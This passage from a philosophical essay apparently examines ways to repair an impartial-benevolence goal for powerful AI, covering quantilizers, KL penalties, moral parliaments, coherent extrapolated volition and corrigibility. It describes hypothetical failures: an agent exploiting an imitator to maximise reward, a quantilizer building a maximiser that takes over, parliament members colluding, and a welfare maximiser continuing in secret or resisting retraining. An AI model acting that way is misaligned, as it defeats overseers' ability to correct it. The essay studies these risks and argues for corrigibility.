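| One train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The other train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and an engineer who checked all but one could still miss the crash.

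Cross and colleagues also find conditions under which an agent's values can respond to *every* attribute that people care about and still be catastrophic. So an engineer could include all the goods on Frankena's list and still fail. These results show that such values are possible, but not that training is likely to produce them. The agent also has more room for error if people regard many states as perfect.

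Adopting a richer theory of welfare loses most of the principle's simplicity and much of its support from debunking. Natural selection can explain why we value friends and knowledge, so the values the engineer now relies on are open to the same debunking. The only part of the original argument left is the claim that everyone's good counts equally, whatever that good consists in.

### Rights and consent

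A side constraint is a limit that an agent must not cross, however much good crossing it would do. A system with side constraints would choose the option with the highest total welfare among those that violate nobody's rights. Suppose it may not kill people or take their property without consent. In the earlier example, one unit of resources supports 1 unit of pleasure in human lives or 50 as hedonium. If people own 10 of the 100 units and refuse to sell, the system can make hedonium only from the other 90, and total pleasure is 4,510 instead of 5,000.

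Forbidding the system to kill people or take their property without consent protects those who are already alive, which is the most urgent need. It does not stop the system from using everything that nobody owns, or from persuading people to sell their property and have no children. The system would still seek the highest total, so it would have a reason to exploit any gap in the definitions of killing, ownership and consent.

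It is also unclear how a constraint applies to risks. Almost everything a powerful system does has some chance of killing somebody, so a ban on all risk would prevent it from distributing vaccines. If the constraint allows risks of up to one in a million for each person, a project affecting all 8 billion people could be expected to kill 8,000 of them.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans could lose out even if nobody violated any rights. Minds that benefited far more than humans from resources could have stronger claims to state aid and natural resources, which would reduce the share humans could defensibly claim.

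Adding rights to the principle fits badly with the debunking argument. Dale and Saad count Greene's attack on deontology among the local debunking arguments, and rights are a central part of deontology. If the engineer dismisses partiality because evolution explains it, then adds a right to life because killing people to make hedonium seems monstrous, she is relying on the same sort of reaction that Greene and Singer wanted to discount.

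She could instead defend the constraints as a precaution. If she is unsure whether the system measures welfare correctly, she has a good utilitarian reason to forbid killing outright, since an apparent justification for killing everyone is more likely to be the system's mistake than to be correct. This defence works even if rights are not part of the moral truth. But it weakens as she becomes more confident in the system, and it gives her no reason to keep the constraints if she is certain that the system is right.

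### Leaving one galaxy for people

Bostrom proposes a compromise in which the AI would turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. A hundred billion galaxies would remain for hedonium, so if galaxies are about equally useful, the preserve would reduce the possible pleasure by about one part in a hundred billion. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's lower estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, the reduction would be one part in 20 billion.

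Bostrom accepts that if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve is not morally permissible, because a better option exists. He would be inclined to choose the preserve anyway, and thinks someone can do so and still place great weight on morality.

Häggström disputes this in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. He thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice because they would contain the same hedonium with or without a preserve. In the Milky Way, Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ flourishing beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. For each being in the preserve, 10²¹ others would never exist. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, Häggström argues, this would be far worse than all the immoral acts in the history of the Earth put together. Excusing it by pointing to the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because more than 7 billion other people are still alive.

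Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve. He does not recommend hedonium everywhere, and he says he does not know what he would do. He objects only on the question of whether preferring the preserve is compatible with taking morality seriously.

Häggström is right by hedonistic utilitarian standards. Hedonistic utilitarians add up amounts of pleasure, and an enormous amount is still enormous when it is a tiny fraction of a larger total. They therefore cannot defend the preserve as an application of their principle. A debunker will add that wanting to keep a galaxy for humans looks like partiality towards our own species.

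Forethought offers a better defence by treating the division as a trade. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority of total utilitarians care about the quantity of welfare everywhere. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both groups get almost everything they want, and neither has to accept the other's morality.

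The trade works because one group is easy to satisfy. Two groups whose values both grow in proportion to resources would gain much less from trading. If hedonists want every galaxy for bliss and their rivals want every galaxy for wisdom, an equal split gives each group half of its ideal. They can do better only if they find what Forethought calls a hybrid good, such as beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If a galaxy of such beings achieved 80 per cent of the best result by each group's standards, both groups would prefer it to a split, but at 40 per cent they would prefer the split.

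Bargaining also gives people a motive to make threats. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat them. Trade requires each party to have something to offer. An AI that already controlled every galaxy would have no reason to bargain with anyone, so its designers would have to build the division into its goal or agree on it while people still had power.

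The division is simple to state and keeps most of the principle's scope, though it gives up equal treatment within the Milky Way. Whether or not there is trade, it also leaves people their own galaxy if the system mismeasures pleasure and fills the other galaxies with something that feels nothing, provided that the system respects the boundary.

### Choosing among the best ordinary actions

Another repair leaves the goal alone and limits how hard the system pursues it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor, then one of the institute's researchers. Her "quantilizer" works in three steps:

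1. It starts from a distribution γ of ordinary actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them.
2. It ranks these actions by expected utility and keeps the top fraction q.
3. It picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. If c(a) is the harm that an action a would do and is never negative, then

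expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary actions.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans for spending a charity's budget. One of them scores extremely well but would cause a disaster that the system's utility function doesn't count. A maximiser is certain to choose that plan. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the best 100 plans and picks one at random, so its chance is 1 in 100. This is 100 times the risk of picking from all the plans at random, the most that the bound allows.

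The bound is reassuring only if ordinary actions are very safe. It also covers only one decision. If the system makes 100 independent choices like this one, it has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster, compared with 1 per cent for the person. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions.

A quantilizer would be very unlikely to create a universe of hedonium, because hardly any ordinary action leads to one. It might still do so by building a maximiser and letting it take over. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if the base distribution γ gives such actions very low probability. This is less reassuring if γ comes from the behaviour of AI engineers, because building powerful optimisers is their job.

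Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simple control tasks and games in which the stated score was misleading. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner made it lean until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learners on all three tasks. But they clearly outperformed imitation of human players only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

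Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if the score can *underestimate* an action's true value without limit. Ordinary behaviour might then be safe on average only because the hidden benefits of some actions offset the hidden harms of others. A quantilizer could discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones.

Developers of language models already use a different limit on optimisation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a penalty on KL divergence from a reference model as the most popular method as of 2026. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, find another weakness, which arises when the reference model is a learned imitation of people whom the designers trust:

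1. In a new situation, a careful imitator cannot be sure what those people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take.
2. It is especially reluctant to rule out *simple* patterns of behaviour.
3. "Get as much reward as possible" is a simple pattern.
4. An agent can therefore wait for something unprecedented to happen and then start maximising its reward, at only a small penalty.

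More training data hardly helps, because simple but unprecedented events keep occurring, as the makers of self-driving cars have found. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator. When they trained a real language model in this way, it exploited the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They call the results bad but not catastrophic.

A quantilizer that learned γ by imitation could have a similar problem. If the learned γ wrongly gave a 1 in 1,000 chance to an action no human would take, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take that action 1 time in 10.

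Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to use designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, instead of relying only on training before deployment. This seems sensible when nobody can define welfare exactly. But the limit prevents unusually good actions as well as unusually bad ones. It also reintroduces partiality, because the system chooses from what ordinary people would do, and they favour their families and their species. The stated goal is as simple as before and keeps whatever support debunking gave it, but the system's behaviour depends heavily on a description of human habits.

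### Acting without knowing which theory is true

So far the engineer has had to choose a theory of welfare. She could instead admit that she does not know which is true and have the system take several into account.

Suppose she gives hedonism a probability of 0.6 and pluralism 0.4. On her version of pluralism, bare pleasure is worthless and a single galaxy of flourishing people achieves 90 per cent of the best possible outcome. She gives each theory's best outcome a score of 100:

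| What the system does | Score if hedonism is true | Score if pluralism is true | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes hedonium everywhere | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Leaves the Milky Way to people | just under 100 | 90 | about 96 |
| Makes no hedonium | 2 | 100 | about 41 |

If she follows the theory she thinks most likely, the system makes hedonium everywhere, but if she maximises the expected score, it leaves the Milky Way to people. She would gain a hundred-billionth more pleasure by following the likeliest theory, but she would be ignoring a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

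The division does so well because pluralism, in this version, is easy to satisfy. For this reason, Forethought recommends giving a small share of resources to easily satisfied views. If value under pluralism instead grew in proportion to the number of galaxies, one galaxy would add almost nothing, and the division would score just under 60. The engineer would then do slightly better with hedonium everywhere.

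The result also depends on how she compares value across theories, as it did in the earlier choice between hedonium and human lives, and neither theory provides an exchange rate. By giving each theory's best outcome a score of 100, she has assumed that the two outcomes are equally important.

She could instead assume that a galaxy of flourishing human lives is worth 1 unit under either theory. If hedonism is true, the Milky Way would be worth 50 units as hedonium, so leaving it to people loses 49. If pluralism is true, leaving it to people gains 1. The expected loss is 0.6 × 49 = 29.4 and the expected gain is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the system should make hedonium everywhere. The preserve would be worthwhile only if a galaxy of human lives were worth more than 73.5 times as much under pluralism as under hedonism.

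Bostrom and Häggström also measure the loss on different scales. Bostrom compares it with the best possible total and finds it tiny, while Häggström compares it with the value of a life and finds it vast.

Debunking can still raise or lower the probability of each theory. But the system would need a full description of every theory, a probability for each, and exchange rates between theories that nobody knows how to justify. This is much more complicated than a single principle.

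### A parliament of AIs

Dale and Saad avoid exchange rates by having AIs with different outlooks vote. They hope that if a debunking argument persuades one of the AIs, it will fail to persuade the others, and the vote will lead to inaction, which people can correct.

The members might differ in their architecture, training data, fine-tuning or instructions. Each would live in a virtual environment and could affect the world only by voting. The parliament would act only when a large majority or all of its members agreed, and people could replace members who proved unsuitable. Dale and Saad also suggest that humans might keep a veto.

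One small proposed test would use a parliament of three copies of GPT-4, playing a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show them invented evidence that evolution explains the belief that premature death is bad. They would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was hypothetical. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

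Such a parliament would probably not convert the universe into hedonium, since the deontologist and the defender of common sense would refuse. It might agree to leave the Milky Way to people and use the other galaxies for hedonium, if nobody else had a claim to them.

Its safety depends on members failing for different reasons, but three copies of one model may share weaknesses whatever roles they play. Members who debate can also lead each other into error. Dale and Saad mention groupthink and collusion, and suggest that members might reason and vote separately. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, models became more willing to accept direct harm after discussing dilemmas in groups, which gives some support to this precaution.

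Requiring agreement also blocks good actions. If each member independently approves a good proposal 90 per cent of the time, a parliament of three will pass it unanimously 73 per cent of the time, and a parliament of twenty only 12 per cent. A company might then prefer a less cautious system. Dale and Saad suggest training one AI to predict the parliament's decisions and act on them, which would be cheaper and faster. But that would return power to a single system, whose predictions might be wrong in the unfamiliar cases that the parliament is meant to handle.

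Dale and Saad accept that their approach suits only situations where waiting is safe. A car on a motorway, for example, cannot wait for a vote. A utilitarian will add that waiting is not safe for the animals on factory farms. A single member that thought the animals' suffering hardly mattered could block reform for as long as it kept its seat.

In a moral parliament, impartial benevolence is only one of several views represented, and the views that debunking was supposed to discredit can have a veto. That makes sense for someone who doubts the debunking argument, but it abandons the idea that the surviving principle should determine what the AI does.

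### Asking what everyone would want

The engineer could also give the AI whatever values people would choose after ideal reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI should do what people would want if they had more knowledge and quicker minds, had become the kind of people they hope to be, and "had grown up farther together".

He starts with a simple case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred had known this, he would have asked for box B, so in one sense that is what he wants. The AI would extend this reasoning to moral questions that Fred has never considered. Yudkowsky would have it keep track of three difficulties:

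- *Spread*: how unpredictable Fred's later wishes are.
- *Muddle*: how far his wishes contradict each other.
- *Distance*: how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. The AI would also need more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to keep it out of one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely or call a programmer.

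A universe of hedonium is an extremely narrow target, so these rules would prevent it unless nearly everyone came to want it. Reflection might also lead people to give up partiality, but if they kept it, the AI would not be impartially benevolent.

Forethought doubts that reflection would produce much agreement. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. The proposal is also not simple. It can be stated in one sentence, but Yudkowsky describes the step that turns Fred's present mind into his extrapolated wishes only as "something complicated".

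The engineer also has to decide whose wishes count. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects that the standard version includes only humans who exist now, and proposes including all sentient beings. If an AI extrapolated only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that built it, or only those of men, everyone else would matter only as much as the included people turned out to care about them after reflection. Few people would accept that risk, and Moret argues that animals and digital minds should not have to bear it either.

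One reply is that if people ought to care about animals, they will do so after enough reflection. Moret answers that we would not trust the chief executive on those grounds, and that humanity's treatment of farmed animals gives us even less reason to trust people here. The stakes could also be much higher, because people might spread wildlife to other planets or run vast numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer. Moret concludes that there are very strong reasons to include all sentient beings, but allows that other considerations could outweigh those reasons.

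This version restores much of the impartiality that makes benevolence attractive. But it is hard to make sense of what a chicken would want if it knew more and thought faster, because a chicken that could reason about ethics would not be much like a chicken. Guardians could speak for its interests instead, but they would need a theory of welfare, which the engineer had hoped to avoid. And if each digital mind has an equal say, whoever can create a trillion minds that want hedonium can decide the result.

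### Benevolence as a trait

These proposals all concern how a system should choose the future of the world, but an engineer could instead build a system that does not try to choose it. A good nurse is benevolent without ranking possible futures of the world. She notices when someone is in pain and gives a stranger the same care as a friend's mother. A system could likewise have equal concern for everyone as one trait among others, such as honesty and respect for the law. AI developers already combine many such traits when they describe their models' values.

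Suppose a health ministry asks such a system to plan a vaccination campaign. The system gives every village equal weight, including those that did not vote for the government. It does not try to take control of the ministry, even if it could then vaccinate more people. The extreme outcomes came from searching everything a system could do for the highest total, but this system only looks for a good way to do its task.

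The system also has to be corrigible. Suppose the ministry halts the campaign because it suspects an error, but the system is almost sure that there is no error and that the delay will kill 1,000 people. A welfare maximiser would have a reason to carry on in secret, whereas a corrigible system would stop and explain why it disagreed.

Accepting correction has to take priority over benevolence, because if the engineer only added a value for obedience to the total, a large enough benefit would outweigh it. A system that treated obedience as worth 500 lives would stop a campaign that would save 400 people when told to, but would continue one that would save 1,000. If correction does take priority, however, the system's benevolence cannot protect anyone from cruel or prejudiced overseers. The engineer could let the system refuse to take part in serious harm while still forbidding it to resist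 being shut down. That would stop the overseers from using it to do such harm, but not from replacing it with a more obedient system.

Dale and Saad warn that corrigibility may leave less room for error in a system's values than one might hope. Benevolence, if strong enough, could give the system a reason to resist retraining even if it were only one trait among several.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a design that might help, an imitator that asks a human for help whenever it is uncertain what a trusted person would do. In theory, this removes the weakness they found in ordinary imitators, which guess in new situations. But the ideal version would need too much computation to run, and the researchers do not yet have the tools to test an approximation.

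This repair keeps less of the original argument than any of the others. Debunking may still give the engineer a reason to train favouritism out of a system, but it gives her no reason to make the system honest or obedient. Deference to a particular group of overseers is itself a kind of partiality. The system also needs several traits, ranked by priority, so its target is not simple.

In return, the engineer needs much less precision about welfare. A nurse can relieve pain without defining it, and a system that never pushes welfare to an extreme can manage with a similarly rough understanding. But that may not be enough for every task. If the overseers asked the system how to use a distant galaxy, it could not choose between hedonium and human lives on the basis of kindness alone, and somebody would have to decide.
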